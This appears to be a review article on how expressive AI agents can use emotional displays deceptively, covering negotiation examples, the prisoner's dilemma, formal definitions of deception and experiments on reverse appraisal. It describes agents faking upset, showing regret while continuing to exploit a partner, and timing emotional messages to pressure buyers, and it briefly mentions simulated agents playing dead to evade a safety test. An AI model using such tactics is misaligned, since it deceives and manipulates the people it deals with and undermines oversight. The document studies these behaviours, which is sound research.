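# Deceptive use of emotional expression by artificial agents in adversarial settings

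## Emotional displays, expressive agents and conflicts of interest

An emotional display is any outward sign that people read as an emotion, such as a smile, a raised voice, an emoji or the sentence "I'm disappointed". Expressive agents are software agents, virtual characters and robots that can produce such signs. People change their decisions in response to these displays, some of which are deceptive. The incentive to deceive is strongest in an adversarial setting, an interaction in which one party can gain at the other's expense.

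A shop uses a software agent to sell a used camera. The shop paid $60 for the camera and has instructed the agent to accept any price above that. The buyer is willing to pay up to $100 but does not know the agent's limit, and offers $80. The agent replies that such a low offer upsets it, and the buyer raises the offer to $90. The agent is the sender of the emotional display, and the buyer is the target, the party whose beliefs or choices the display is meant to change. The shop is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and it receives the extra $10. The tactic depends on private information, since each side knows its own limit but not the other's. If the buyer had known that the shop paid only $60, the buyer would probably have ignored the complaint.

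An agent's emotional display can influence observers even if the agent feels nothing. Van Kleef and Côté (2021), in *The Social Effects of Emotions*, define an emotional expression as a public display that suggests an emotion, whether or not the sender has it. Psychologists disagree about whether human facial expressions reveal inner feelings or signal social motives. On the second view, tears are a request for support and may come without distress. Van Kleef and Côté argue that this dispute matters little for the effect on observers, who draw information from the display either way.

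### From event to display, and from display to observer

Most theorists explain how emotions arise in people with some version of appraisal theory. *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making* (Gratch and de Melo, 2019) describes the theory as a sequence. First, a person appraises an event, which means evaluating it against their goals and beliefs, often without being aware of doing so. The pattern of evaluations then produces an emotion, which shows in the face, voice or posture.

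The theories differ in detail but largely agree that people check whether an event is new, whether it helps or hinders a goal, how certain it is, who is responsible for it, whether they can cope with it, and whether it breaks a social norm. An event that helps a goal brings joy, and one that hinders it brings sadness. Anger also requires that someone else caused the setback and that the angry person has some power to do something about it. People feel guilt when they caused the setback themselves and broke a norm in doing so. Regret, which appears often in the experiments, combines a setback with self-blame.

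On this theory, a seller who is upset by an $80 offer sees it as a setback and blames the buyer. The buyer can then infer the seller's likely limit from the reply, which researchers call reverse appraisal. But the selling agent skipped the appraisal. A program can write that an offer is upsetting without first evaluating it as bad, and its designer can attach those words to any event.

The Emotions as Social Information (EASI) account, which the psychologist Gerben van Kleef proposed in *How emotions regulate social life* (2009), describes two routes by which an emotional display influences an observer's behaviour. The first is inference. In negotiation studies that van Kleef and Côté review, people took a counterpart's anger as a sign of toughness and ambition, happiness as a sign of leniency, and disappointment as a sign that the counterpart had hoped for more. The second is emotional reaction,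 in which the display changes what the observer feels, and that feeling shapes the observer's choice. The feeling may match the display, as when anger provokes anger, or complement it, as anger can cause fear, disappointment can cause guilt, and sadness can draw sympathy. This route also includes liking or disliking the sender.

Inference and emotional reaction can lead to different behaviour. A buyer who infers from an angry reply that the seller is near its limit may raise the offer, while a buyer who gets angry in return may leave. Van Kleef and Côté expect inference to weigh more when observers are motivated and able to think the display through and find it appropriate to the situation, and emotional reaction to weigh more otherwise. Responses also depend on the setting. In competitive negotiations and economic games, a counterpart's happiness tends to draw competitive responses, presumably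 because a contented opponent seems able to concede more.

The account also covers machines without faces. Its proponents predict that faces, voices, postures, text and symbols all produce the same kinds of effect, though not necessarily of the same size. This prediction has decent support. In studies of online bargaining and dispute resolution, anger and happiness spread through text messages alone. That is hard to explain with the older theory that people copy a facial expression and then feel the emotion because of their own muscle movements, and the evidence for that mechanism is mixed at best.

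### Virtual characters, robots and language-model agents

Much of the controlled evidence comes from experiments with virtual characters, which are computer-generated figures. Gratch and de Melo call them virtual confederates, after the human accomplices whom psychologists plant in experiments. The experimenter can hold a character's moves fixed and vary only its face. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) used the face of a young man or woman, animated in real time, that showed joy, regret, anger or no emotion after each round of a game, depending on the outcome. A rule that selects an emotion for each state of an interaction is an emotion policy. Participants believed until the debriefing that another person was behind the face, so experiments of this type are direct evidence of how people respond to displays they believe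 are human, and only indirect evidence of how they respond to a machine's.

Terada and Takeuchi (2017), in *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, mounted a monitor as the head of a small humanoid robot and drew a face on it in a few lines. Twenty-six students played against it in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Each student had a minute to choose an offer out of 100 points by moving a slider. For half of them, the corners of the robot's mouth rose and fell with the slider, after a one-second delay. Those students offered 51.6 points on average, compared with 38.7 for the students who saw a still face. The difference appeared even though ten of the 13 students who saw the mouth move realised that a program controlled it.

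That is a large effect from a very small sample, and it has another possible explanation. The mouth was a straight line only when the offer was 50, so some students may have been adjusting the offer just to straighten the mouth. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the smile from that of the frown.

Language-model agents display emotion in words. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) had a buyer agent and a seller agent haggle over 350 real consumer products, with each agent prompted to display an emotion or given none. The paper treats emotion as an experimental variable and does not claim that the models feel it. Seven human annotators compared the intended emotions with the ones they perceived, and agreement ranged from about 72 to 86 percent. However, the main prompt could also prescribe a bargaining strategy, as when it instructed angry agents to respond firmly and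 resist aggressive discount requests. A version with only the emotion label produced broadly similar deal rates, which partly addresses this problem, though a model may well associate the word "anger" with the same strategy.

Expressive agents become a problem for multiagent systems, in which many agents and people interact, because they act for principals whose interests differ. Gratch and de Melo expected in 2019 that people would increasingly deal with machines acting on somebody's behalf, and Luca and colleagues think that buyers' and sellers' agents may soon negotiate directly with each other across much of the consumer market. Some systems read emotions as well as show them. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes recent embodied negotiators that build facial affect into their strategies. In a multiagent system, an emotional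 display may reach a person, another agent, or a person whose agent has filtered it first.

In the simulations by Luca and colleagues, changing the buyer's emotion moved the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 0.39 percent to 28.91 percent, although half the trials allowed no valid deal because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. Most of that difference probably comes from the buyer agent's own conduct, since the buyer makes the final decision to accept, so it is weaker evidence of how the opposing agent responds to a display. Dishonest displays also pose a risk to the whole population. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) models simulated agents whose displays affect their reputations. In *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?*, an essay on that model, Gratch (2025) concludes that widespread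 dishonesty in emotional signalling would undermine cooperation.

### The games

Researchers study these conflicts of interest in a few standard games. The most common is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. De Melo and Terada used the following payoffs, in points that counted towards a $30 lottery.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
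|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 5, other 5 | You 2, other 7 |
| **You defect** | You 7, other 2 | You 3, other 3 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, with 7 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 2 against a defector. Yet if both players reason this way, they get 3 each when they could have had 5. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* explains that repetition does not change this argument if the number of rounds is finite and known, because the last round can be treated as a single game, and by backward reasoning so can every earlier round. In practice, people often cooperate anyway. Repetition also gives emotional displays a context, since a smile after mutual cooperation is a reaction to a quite different event from a smile after a successful betrayal.

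In alternating-offer bargaining, two sides exchange proposals until one accepts, one walks away or time runs out. Luca and colleagues use a version in which the seller names a price each round and the buyer accepts, rejects or counters. Only the seller knows the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knows the budget. They can agree on any price between the cost and the budget, and within that range every dollar one side gains comes from the other. The ultimatum game has the same conflict but allows only one offer.

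In the trust game, an investor sends any part of their money to a partner, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures the investor's trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), the investor was a person with 100 points, the trustee was an AI system, and the multiplier was three. If the investor sends everything, the trustee can return 150 and leave both with 150, or keep all 300, leaving the investor with nothing. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, people took more financial risk with a partner whose face looked trustworthy.

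### Extortion and generous strategies

A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can follow a rule that reacts to the previous round. Tit-for-tat, the best known, copies whatever the opponent did last. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that some rules of this kind do something stronger. They fix a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, describe the relation with a baseline *l* and a slope *s*, which amounts to:

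opponent's payoff − *l* = *s* × (own payoff − *l*)

An extortion strategy sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual defection, 3 points in the table. With a slope of one third, the extortioner's gain above 3 is always three times the opponent's. De Melo and Terada's version defects in the first round. After that it cooperates with a probability of 69.2 percent following mutual cooperation and 53.8 percent following a round in which it exploited the opponent, and otherwise it defects. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 5.7 points a round in the long run and the opponent about 3.9. The opponent does badly, but still better than the 3 points of mutual defection. The extortioner has leverage because cooperating remains the opponent's most profitable reply.

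A generous strategy sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual cooperation, 5 points, so the generous player bears most of any shortfall below 5. It cooperates in the first round and whenever the opponent cooperated in the previous one. It also sometimes forgives defection, cooperating 18.2 percent of the time after being exploited and 36.4 percent of the time after mutual defection. A permanent defector would average about 4.2 points to the generous player's 2.7, but would have earned 5 by cooperating.

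Theorists had doubts about extortion early on. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) argues that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution in a population, though it can help cooperation start. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies do well in all but the smallest populations.

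Hilbe and colleagues then tested extortionate and generous strategies on people. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what their opponent was. The extortionate programs out-earned the students they faced, as mathematically guaranteed. But students cooperated in only 34.2 percent of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 67.7 percent against generous ones, and the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Against the harsher extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percent less reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents a round and their own by 1.1 cents.

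The students in that experiment saw no face and exchanged no messages. Their unwillingness to go along with the extortioner limited its earnings, and a program that displayed regret each time it exploited them might have weakened that unwillingness.

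## What makes a machine's emotional display deceptive

If the extortionate program had displayed regret each time it exploited a student, the display would, on one view, have been deceptive simply because the program feels no regret. The same reasoning would make every smile, sigh and angry message from a machine deceptive. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) attributes this view to Selmer Bringsjord and Micah Clark (*Red-Pill Robots Only, Please*, 2012) and rejects it.

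### The argument that all machine emotion deceives

Angelika-Nikita and colleagues report the argument that machines have no emotions, so any emotional expression by a machine is deceptive by definition. As reported, the argument needs more premises to be valid.

1. Anyone who produces an emotional display asserts that they have the feeling it expresses.
2. Machines have no feelings.
3. So a machine that produces an emotional display asserts something false.
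4. Anyone who asserts something false deceives.
5. So every emotional display by a machine deceives.

Bringsjord and Clark also conclude that such displays are unethical, which takes the further premise that deception is always wrong.

Some people would dispute the claim that machines have no feelings, but other parts of the argument are weaker. A false assertion deceives only if somebody believes it, and theatre audiences do not feel cheated when actors weep. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) recasts the illusions that speaking machines and computer games create in terms of magic and performance. The comparison suits a game character better than a selling agent, because a magician's audience expects tricks, while a buyer who gets an upset message from a shop may not know that a program wrote it.

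Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) defend a version that avoids this problem, in which a robot deceives anyone who believes that it has emotions and cares about them, even if nobody intended to create that belief. Deception then depends on what the observer believes, so not every display is deceptive. Most of the students who saw Terada and Takeuchi's robot move its mouth realised that a program controlled it, and they probably did not think it was pleased with them. By contrast, the participants whose data Angelika-Nikita and colleagues analysed believed that they could see how another player felt.

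Angelika-Nikita, Gratch and colleagues call the argument against machines' emotional displays naïve because it assumes that human expressions always reflect real feelings. People regulate their expressions all the time. Someone who has wronged a partner may show regret to signal an honest intention to repair the relationship, and the signal can work whether or not they feel regret. A machine's display can work the same way. The researchers conclude that banning such displays would remove a useful tool for coordination, and that ethicists should instead examine a display's social function and the intent behind it.

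The point about human faces does not on its own refute Bringsjord and Clark's argument. They can accept that many human displays are false, as long as observers treat displays as evidence of feeling. Similarly, a forged banknote can fool people because most banknotes are real. People who fake regret may be deceiving observers too.

The regret example is more damaging because it challenges the premise that a display asserts a feeling and nothing else of importance. If a display of regret mainly conveys "I will make it up to you", that premise is wrong, and a machine that goes on to cooperate has conveyed something true. The premise also conflicts with reverse appraisal, in which observers use a display to infer what the sender wants and will do next.

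An appeal to intent does not settle whether a display is deceptive, because a kind motive may excuse a deception but does not make it honest. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues cite a defence of lies that benefit the person who hears them. That defence seldom applies in adversarial settings, where a display benefits the agent because the target gives something up. They also concede, based on their own prisoner's dilemma data, that agents can manipulate people's feelings with displays unrelated to the agents' intentions. The appeal to intent therefore defeats the blanket claim about machines, but it does not show that any particular display is honest.

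### Feeling, evaluation and situation

A buyer who reads that an $80 offer has upset the seller can conclude that the seller feels bad, sees the offer as a setback, and will probably refuse it because the seller's limit is near or above $80. In the original camera example, where the shop paid $60, all of these conclusions are false. The offer is $20 above the agent's minimum, and the agent would have taken it.

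Now suppose the shop had paid $85. The agent still feels nothing, but the offer is a real setback and the agent will refuse it. A buyer who then pays $90 has understood the deal correctly, even if they mistakenly believe the agent has feelings. A display can also accurately show how the agent evaluates an offer while misleading the buyer about what the agent intends to do. For example, an agent that was aiming for $95 can truthfully show disappointment at $80 and still plan to accept.

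A program can evaluate an offer without feeling anything, by comparing it with a target and acting on the result. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) describes a virtual character designed on this principle. The character "has" an emotion when the program triggers an internal representation of that emotion's cognitive structure. It is deceiving if its face deliberately shows a different emotion, or none. An engineer can check this by comparing the internal representation with the facial expression, without settling whether the character feels anything.

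Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, sorts robotic deception differently, by where the misrepresented fact lies:

- External state deception misrepresents or omits something about the world outside the robot, as when a selling robot lies about what a camera cost.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot does have, as when a friendly face distracts a buyer from the fact that the robot is recording them.

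Danaher argues that superficial state deception is best not thought of as deception, although critics often call it that, and that hidden state deception is a form of betrayal. On this view, most of what worries Bringsjord and Clark is not deceptive and may be harmless.

That seems right for feelings but not for intentions. A robot that shows regret may lack the feeling of regret, or it may lack any plan to behave better. Both are internal states that the robot appears to have but doesn't, but only the missing plan makes the other player lose points. Danaher's types can also overlap in a single display. The camera agent's complaint suggests distress that the agent lacks, conceals its instruction to accept anything above $60, and misleads the buyer about what the shop paid.

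### Castelfranchi and Poggi's definition

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Isabella Poggi define deception by the sender's goals. In the version that Poggi and colleagues give, an agent A deceives an agent B under these conditions:

- A has the goal that B hold a false belief, or lack a true one, about something relevant to B.
- A also has the goal that B not find out about this.
- A uses some means to achieve it, which may be a statement, a facial expression or an omission.

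The secrecy condition separates deception from irony. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour wants the listener to notice that they do not mean it. Castelfranchi and Poggi call such cases recitation. Relevance matters because people use beliefs to pursue their goals. A diner who ate a hot dog and tells the cashier it was a hamburger does not deceive if both cost the same. By that standard, a selling agent's feelings are often irrelevant to the buyer, while the lowest price it will accept is nearly always relevant. A companion robot's feelings may be relevant, since its owner may care a good deal about whether the robot is fond of them.

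Whether a sender deliberately deceives depends on what the sender believes to be true. Ptolemy did not deceive anyone by teaching that the sun went round the earth, because he believed it. Someone who passes on a claim they think is false deceives even if the claim turns out to be true.

This definition covers more than fake expressions. Poggi and colleagues distinguish six ways of deceiving and illustrate most of them with emotions. An angry person may stay completely still (omission) or cover the anger with a friendly smile (masking). Someone amused may bite their lips to hold back a laugh (concealment), and someone who dislikes a colleague may smile at them warmly (falsification). A person asked whether they are disappointed may answer "Not at all!" (negation), or they may leave a wrong guess uncorrected (false confirmation). A selling agent that keeps a neutral face when an offer far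 exceeds its target is deceiving by omission if the neutral face is meant to keep the buyer from noticing how good the offer is.

Their own virtual character fits the definition awkwardly, because showing an expression that people are meant to recognise as fake is closer to recitation than to deception. They wanted people to be able to tell the character's fake expressions from its genuine ones, so its false smile lacks the wrinkles that a real smile produces around the eyes.

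### Deception in structural causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2023 that relies only on behaviour. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game with arrows running from each variable to the ones it affects. The variables are chance events, the players' decisions and the players' payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state the conditions on which a signaller *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ:

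1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *D*ᵀ.
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false.
3. *S* does not believe φ.

With *I* for "intentionally causes" and *B* for "believes", this amounts to:

*S* deceives *T* about φ ⇔ *I*ₛ(*D*ᵀ) ∧ *B*ₜ(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬*B*ₛ(φ)

An agent believes φ, in this technical sense, if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for this by supposing that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If some other action would then be just as good for the agent, it intended the outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, since he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend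 to destroy the neighbour's car that burns with it.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, *S* and *T*. *S* has a 90 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only *S* knows which. *S* defends or retreats. *T* sees this and decides whether to attack, but wants to attack only a weak opponent. *S* gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, *S* always defends, and *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. A weak *S* gets 2 points by defending, but if it retreated, it would be attacked and get only 1 point.

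When *S* is weak, it deceives *T* about being strong. *T* holds back as though *S* were strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that *S* was weak. *S* knows that it is weak. It defends to prevent an attack, because a weak *S* would do better to retreat and collect all 3 points if *T* were certain not to attack. A negotiator in a weak position who shows an angry face is bluffing in the same way.

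The camera agent's complaint meets the conditions too. The buyer raises the offer as though the shop would refuse $80, and would not have raised it after seeing the agent's instructions. The agent does not act as though the shop would refuse $80, since it would accept that price if the buyer offered no more. It complains to get more money, and if it were certain to get $90 anyway, a neutral reply would have worked just as well.

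Now let φ be the proposition that the agent feels upset. Whether the agent deceives the buyer about φ depends on why the buyer raises the offer. A buyer who raises it only because the shop seems close to its limit would do the same after learning that the agent feels nothing. On the behavioural definition, that buyer's conduct reveals no belief about the agent's feelings. A buyer who raises the offer out of sympathy would lower it again after learning this. So in a causal game, a machine deceives people about its feelings only when their decisions depend on those feelings. Bringsjord and Clark's argument therefore holds only for the sympathetic buyer.

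The two definitions disagree about failed attempts. Castelfranchi and Poggi judge deception by the sender's aim, so a display that fools nobody can still be deceptive. Under the causal-game definition, such a display is not deceptive, because the target must end up with a false belief.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

A display can change a decision without being deceptive. Influence is the broadest term. In the account by Poggi and colleagues, A influences B by causing B to pursue a goal that B would not otherwise have pursued, or to give one up. Doctors influence patients by advising them against fried food, and the camera agent influences the buyer.

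Persuasion and deception both work by getting the target to accept a proposition. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) distinguish them by whether the sender acts as though the proposition is true, as a persuader does and a deceiver does not. A selling agent that calls an $80 offer too low is persuading if the lowest price it would accept is $85 and deceiving if that price is $60, even if its words and tone are the same in both cases.

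Manipulation has no settled definition, but the word is most useful for influence that exploits a weakness in how people decide instead of giving them a reason to decide differently. Manipulation does not require a falsehood. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that is rewarded for keeping a user watching, which it can do by showing content the user likes or content that is addictive. They call the second policy manipulative, although a user who cannot stop watching may have no false beliefs about the content.

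An agent can manipulate someone in the same way with a true display. Suppose a private seller needs the money for rent and is close to tears, and her agent tells the buyer this in a trembling voice 30 seconds before the deadline. Everything the buyer believes about her as a result is true, but the agent chose the voice and the timing because a buyer who feels guilty and rushed will not check what other sellers charge. A calm message an hour earlier would have given the buyer the same facts and more time to use them.

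True displays can also deceive if they lead the target to a false conclusion about something else, as when the agent truthfully shows disappointment at $80 so that the buyer will expect a refusal. Starace and colleagues report that a deceptive character in a role-playing game used misdirection (mostly true statements and selective framing) rather than fabrication 95.8 percent of the time. The targets were profiles generated by a language model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would work on people. But it suggests that checking each statement for truth would miss most of the deception in a system like that one.

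### Five cases

A virtual sales assistant smiles politely at a customer after rejecting their complaint. The smile does not correspond to any feeling or favourable evaluation. Poggi and colleagues would usually class it as recitation, since both sides know that such smiles are conventional, and the smile actually conveys respect for the customer. It differs little from a receptionist's smile, and it is hard to find a false belief that changes the customer's decision. The smile becomes deceptive if the customer takes it to mean that a refund is still possible and the shop uses it to give that impression. It may also be deceptive for customers who do not know the convention, such as young children.

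Suppose an agent selling a used camera has a lower limit of $85 and responds angrily to an $80 offer. The agent feels no anger, but it does evaluate the offer as inadequate and will refuse it, so the display is sincere in the sense that matters for the deal. It could still mislead in smaller ways. Anger normally implies that the other party is to blame, but the buyer has done nothing wrong by offering $80. It may also suggest that the agent is about to break off talks when it would keep haggling. If the buyer gives in because the message is frightening, the agent has pressured them without deceiving them about its limit.

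Regret followed by repeated exploitation is the clearest deception of the five. A player who sees regret after a betrayal can reasonably infer that the sender disapproves of what it did and will try to do better. But De Melo and Terada's extortion strategy follows a fixed rule. It sometimes cooperates after exploiting its opponent, so a display of regret could come just before a friendly move, but it also occasionally defects after mutual cooperation. If the designer added the regret to keep the opponent cooperating, the causal-game conditions hold for as long as the opponent believes it. An opponent who no longer believes the regret by the tenth round is no longer deceived, even though the display is still meant to deceive.

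Luca and colleagues gave their agents prompts like "You feel angry". A model that turns firm under this prompt, and conciliatory under a different one, acts as though it were angry. On the behavioural definition, it may therefore count as believing that it is angry, in which case it does not deceive anyone about its anger. But the principal who wrote the prompt deceives the other side through the model if the principal knows that the offer is acceptable and wants the other side to think otherwise. Starace and colleagues likewise place intent at the level of design, and do not excuse developers who fail to understand what their systems do.

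If the prompt also includes an instruction to hold out for a better price, the anger matches what the model will do, as with the agent that has an $85 limit. If the prompt includes only the label, the model might write a furious message and then accept the next offer, whatever it is.

Finally, an agent may learn to express distress only because doing so raised its reward in training, without a designer writing the rule or anyone telling it to mislead. This display is not necessarily deceptive, because it gives buyers accurate information if the agent learned to show distress only when an offer comes close to its limit. The case is harder to judge if the agent learned to show distress at any offer, including very good ones.

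### Does deception need intent?

Castelfranchi and Poggi distinguish deception that serves a conscious goal from deception that serves a biological function. The second category seems to fit machines that mislead without intending to. A shelduck that pretends to limp draws a predator away from its chicks, but it need not have planned to create a false belief. Natural selection kept the behaviour because it worked, and reward in training plays much the same role. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) mentions simulated agents that learned to play dead during a safety test designed to remove the fastest-replicating variants. The paper defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true, and does not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals.

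*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also defines deception without requiring intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own and acts reasonably on it, in a way that benefits or could benefit the signaller. This definition alone could count lucky mistakes as deception, such as when a model invents a reference that pleases the user but has no strategy behind it. To exclude these, Chen and colleagues look for signals that become more likely when they benefit the signaller, that recur in similar situations, and that demonstrably change what the receiver believes and does. The selling agent's indiscriminate distress could meet all three criteria, but an experimenter would have to vary the display and check that buyers' beliefs and offers change with it.

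Ward and colleagues keep the requirement of intent but make it testable, so a learned display might still count as deceptive. If the agent stops expressing distress once the buyer is certain to pay $90 whatever it writes, it was expressing distress to raise the price. If it carries on, raising the price was not by itself its reason. They apply this test to an agent that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin.

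Intent is a poor requirement for calling a learned display deceptive. Training may have produced a selling agent's distress because it raised prices, but the finished agent may show distress out of habit, even when it makes no difference. A strict intent test would clear this agent but count an otherwise identical one as deceptive if it adapted its distress to the situation, even though each costs the buyer the same $10.

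The test can also find intent where there is none. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent adapts optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when the new policy is strictly better. Current systems probably do not meet these conditions, so the proof does not guarantee a match for them.

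Intent still matters for blame. A developer who discovers that an agent gets better prices by faking distress, and keeps it running for that reason, has an intention even if the agent has none. But the buyer is the target of a deception if the agent produces the display because it creates a false belief about the agent's evaluation, intention or situation. This can happen when the agent plans the display or when past rewards have reinforced it. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that robot deception is best understood through its effects on the recipient, including the gradual loss of trust between people. That criterion is too broad, since an honest display that somebody misreads can have the same effects.

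## How people infer intentions from an agent's emotional displays

Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates, the partner defects, and the partner's face then shows regret. Whether the regret misleads the player depends on what the player infers from it. Since the early 2010s, Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and their colleagues have argued that people make these inferences largely by reverse appraisal, working back from the display to how the sender evaluates the situation and what the sender intends.

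### From a display to an expected move

On Gratch and de Melo's account, the player's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The player notes what happened. The partner defected against someone who cooperated.
2. The player reads the partner's face as regret.
3. Regret comes from disliking an outcome and blaming oneself for it, so the partner must see the round that way.
4. A partner who only wanted points would be pleased with the round. This one probably wanted both sides to cooperate.
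5. The player therefore expects the partner to cooperate next time.

*Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) uses two functions to describe how people infer mental states from emotional displays. Appraisal maps an event and a mental state to an emotion. Reverse appraisal infers the mental state from the event and the emotion. Because this inference depends on the event, the same smile can support opposite conclusions depending on whether it follows mutual cooperation or a betrayal.

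Reverse appraisal is a theory of how observers reason, and Gratch and de Melo point out that it could be right even if appraisal theory is wrong about where emotions come from. People may be applying a folk theory of emotion, which they can also apply to a program.

Emotional displays can also affect people through social appraisal, in which someone else's emotion changes how observers evaluate their own situation. In one experiment that Gratch and de Melo describe, students reacted more angrily to a poor grade when other students were angry about it, and more sadly when the others were sad. In reverse appraisal, by contrast, a player uses the partner's display to learn about the partner.

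### Do perceived appraisals carry the effect?

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues ran five experiments to test the theory. In the first, 40 people, mostly students, played 25 rounds against a virtual character that defected first and then always played tit-for-tat. Half the participants saw the character show joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them. The other half saw it show regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting them. Participants cooperated in 44.6 percent of rounds when the expressions suited a cooperative player, and in 23.8 percent when they suited a competitive one. The sample was small and the result only just significant, but both groups faced the same strategy and the same two expressions, so the timing of the expressions probably caused the difference.

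The second experiment compared facial expressions with explicit statements of appraisal. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine the first round of a game with Ethan, showed them a video of Ethan's reaction, and asked how likely Ethan was to cooperate next, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). One group saw an expression, another saw a line of text, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. For joy the text was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". The table gives the average ratings.

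| Reaction | Neither | Face | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

Text worked about as well as a face, and combining them made little difference. The last row is the most relevant to deception. A character that showed regret just after exploiting someone was rated 4.63, well above the 3.70 for a character that cooperated and showed no emotion. Joy after exploitation had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants had already learned what they needed to know from the defection.

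De Melo and colleagues then asked whether emotional displays affect behaviour through perceived appraisals. In the third experiment, 145 students played 15 rounds and rated how the character saw each outcome before choosing their next move. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a display's effect occurs through an intermediate variable. After mutual cooperation, joy and regret affected people's choices through their judgement of how good the outcome was for the character. After exploitation, regret affected choices through their judgement of how much the character blamed itself.

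The fourth experiment used imagined games with 1,256 people and paired each of the game's four outcomes with joy, anger, sadness, regret and a neutral face. Averaged over the outcomes, the character's emotion made no significant difference to expected cooperation, but its effect depended on the outcome that came before it. For example, when the participant had exploited the character, anger lowered expected cooperation by about 0.84 points through perceived appraisals, and about two-thirds of that came from participants thinking the character blamed them.

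A mediation analysis only correlates two sets of answers, so the fifth experiment manipulated appraisals directly. Another 426 people read typed statements of the character's appraisals while its face stayed neutral. Gratch and de Melo report that these statements changed expected cooperation in much the same way as facial expressions had.

This is good evidence that people infer appraisals from displays and use them, but weaker evidence that the appraisal comes first. Someone who reads "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" will probably think of regret, so the sentence may work by bringing the emotion to mind. In the third experiment, the questions between rounds may also have prompted students to reason in terms they would not otherwise have used.

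Appraisals do not seem to account for the whole effect either. De Melo, Gratch and colleagues ran two earlier experiments, with 405 and 202 people, for *Reverse appraisal* (2012). After the character exploited participants, each extra point of guilt they saw in it was associated with a 0.52-point rise in expected cooperation. Perceived appraisals accounted for 0.29 of this, leaving 0.23 that the ratings did not capture. Joy after exploitation also lowered expected cooperation, from 3.11 to 2.37. Participants saw several reactions to the same outcome and could compare a smile with a blank face, which may be why joy had this effect in the 2012 study but not in the 2014 one.

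People who expect a partner to cooperate do not always cooperate themselves. In a 2015 study by Stratou and colleagues, described by Gratch and de Melo, pairs of people played a game over a video link without speaking. Players' smiles predicted cooperation, but their opponents were more likely to defect against someone whose face signalled cooperation. The opponents apparently read the signal correctly and took advantage of it. A deceptive agent that shows regret therefore gains most from targets who want to cooperate with a cooperative partner, while others may exploit it.

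### What regret is worth to a deceiver

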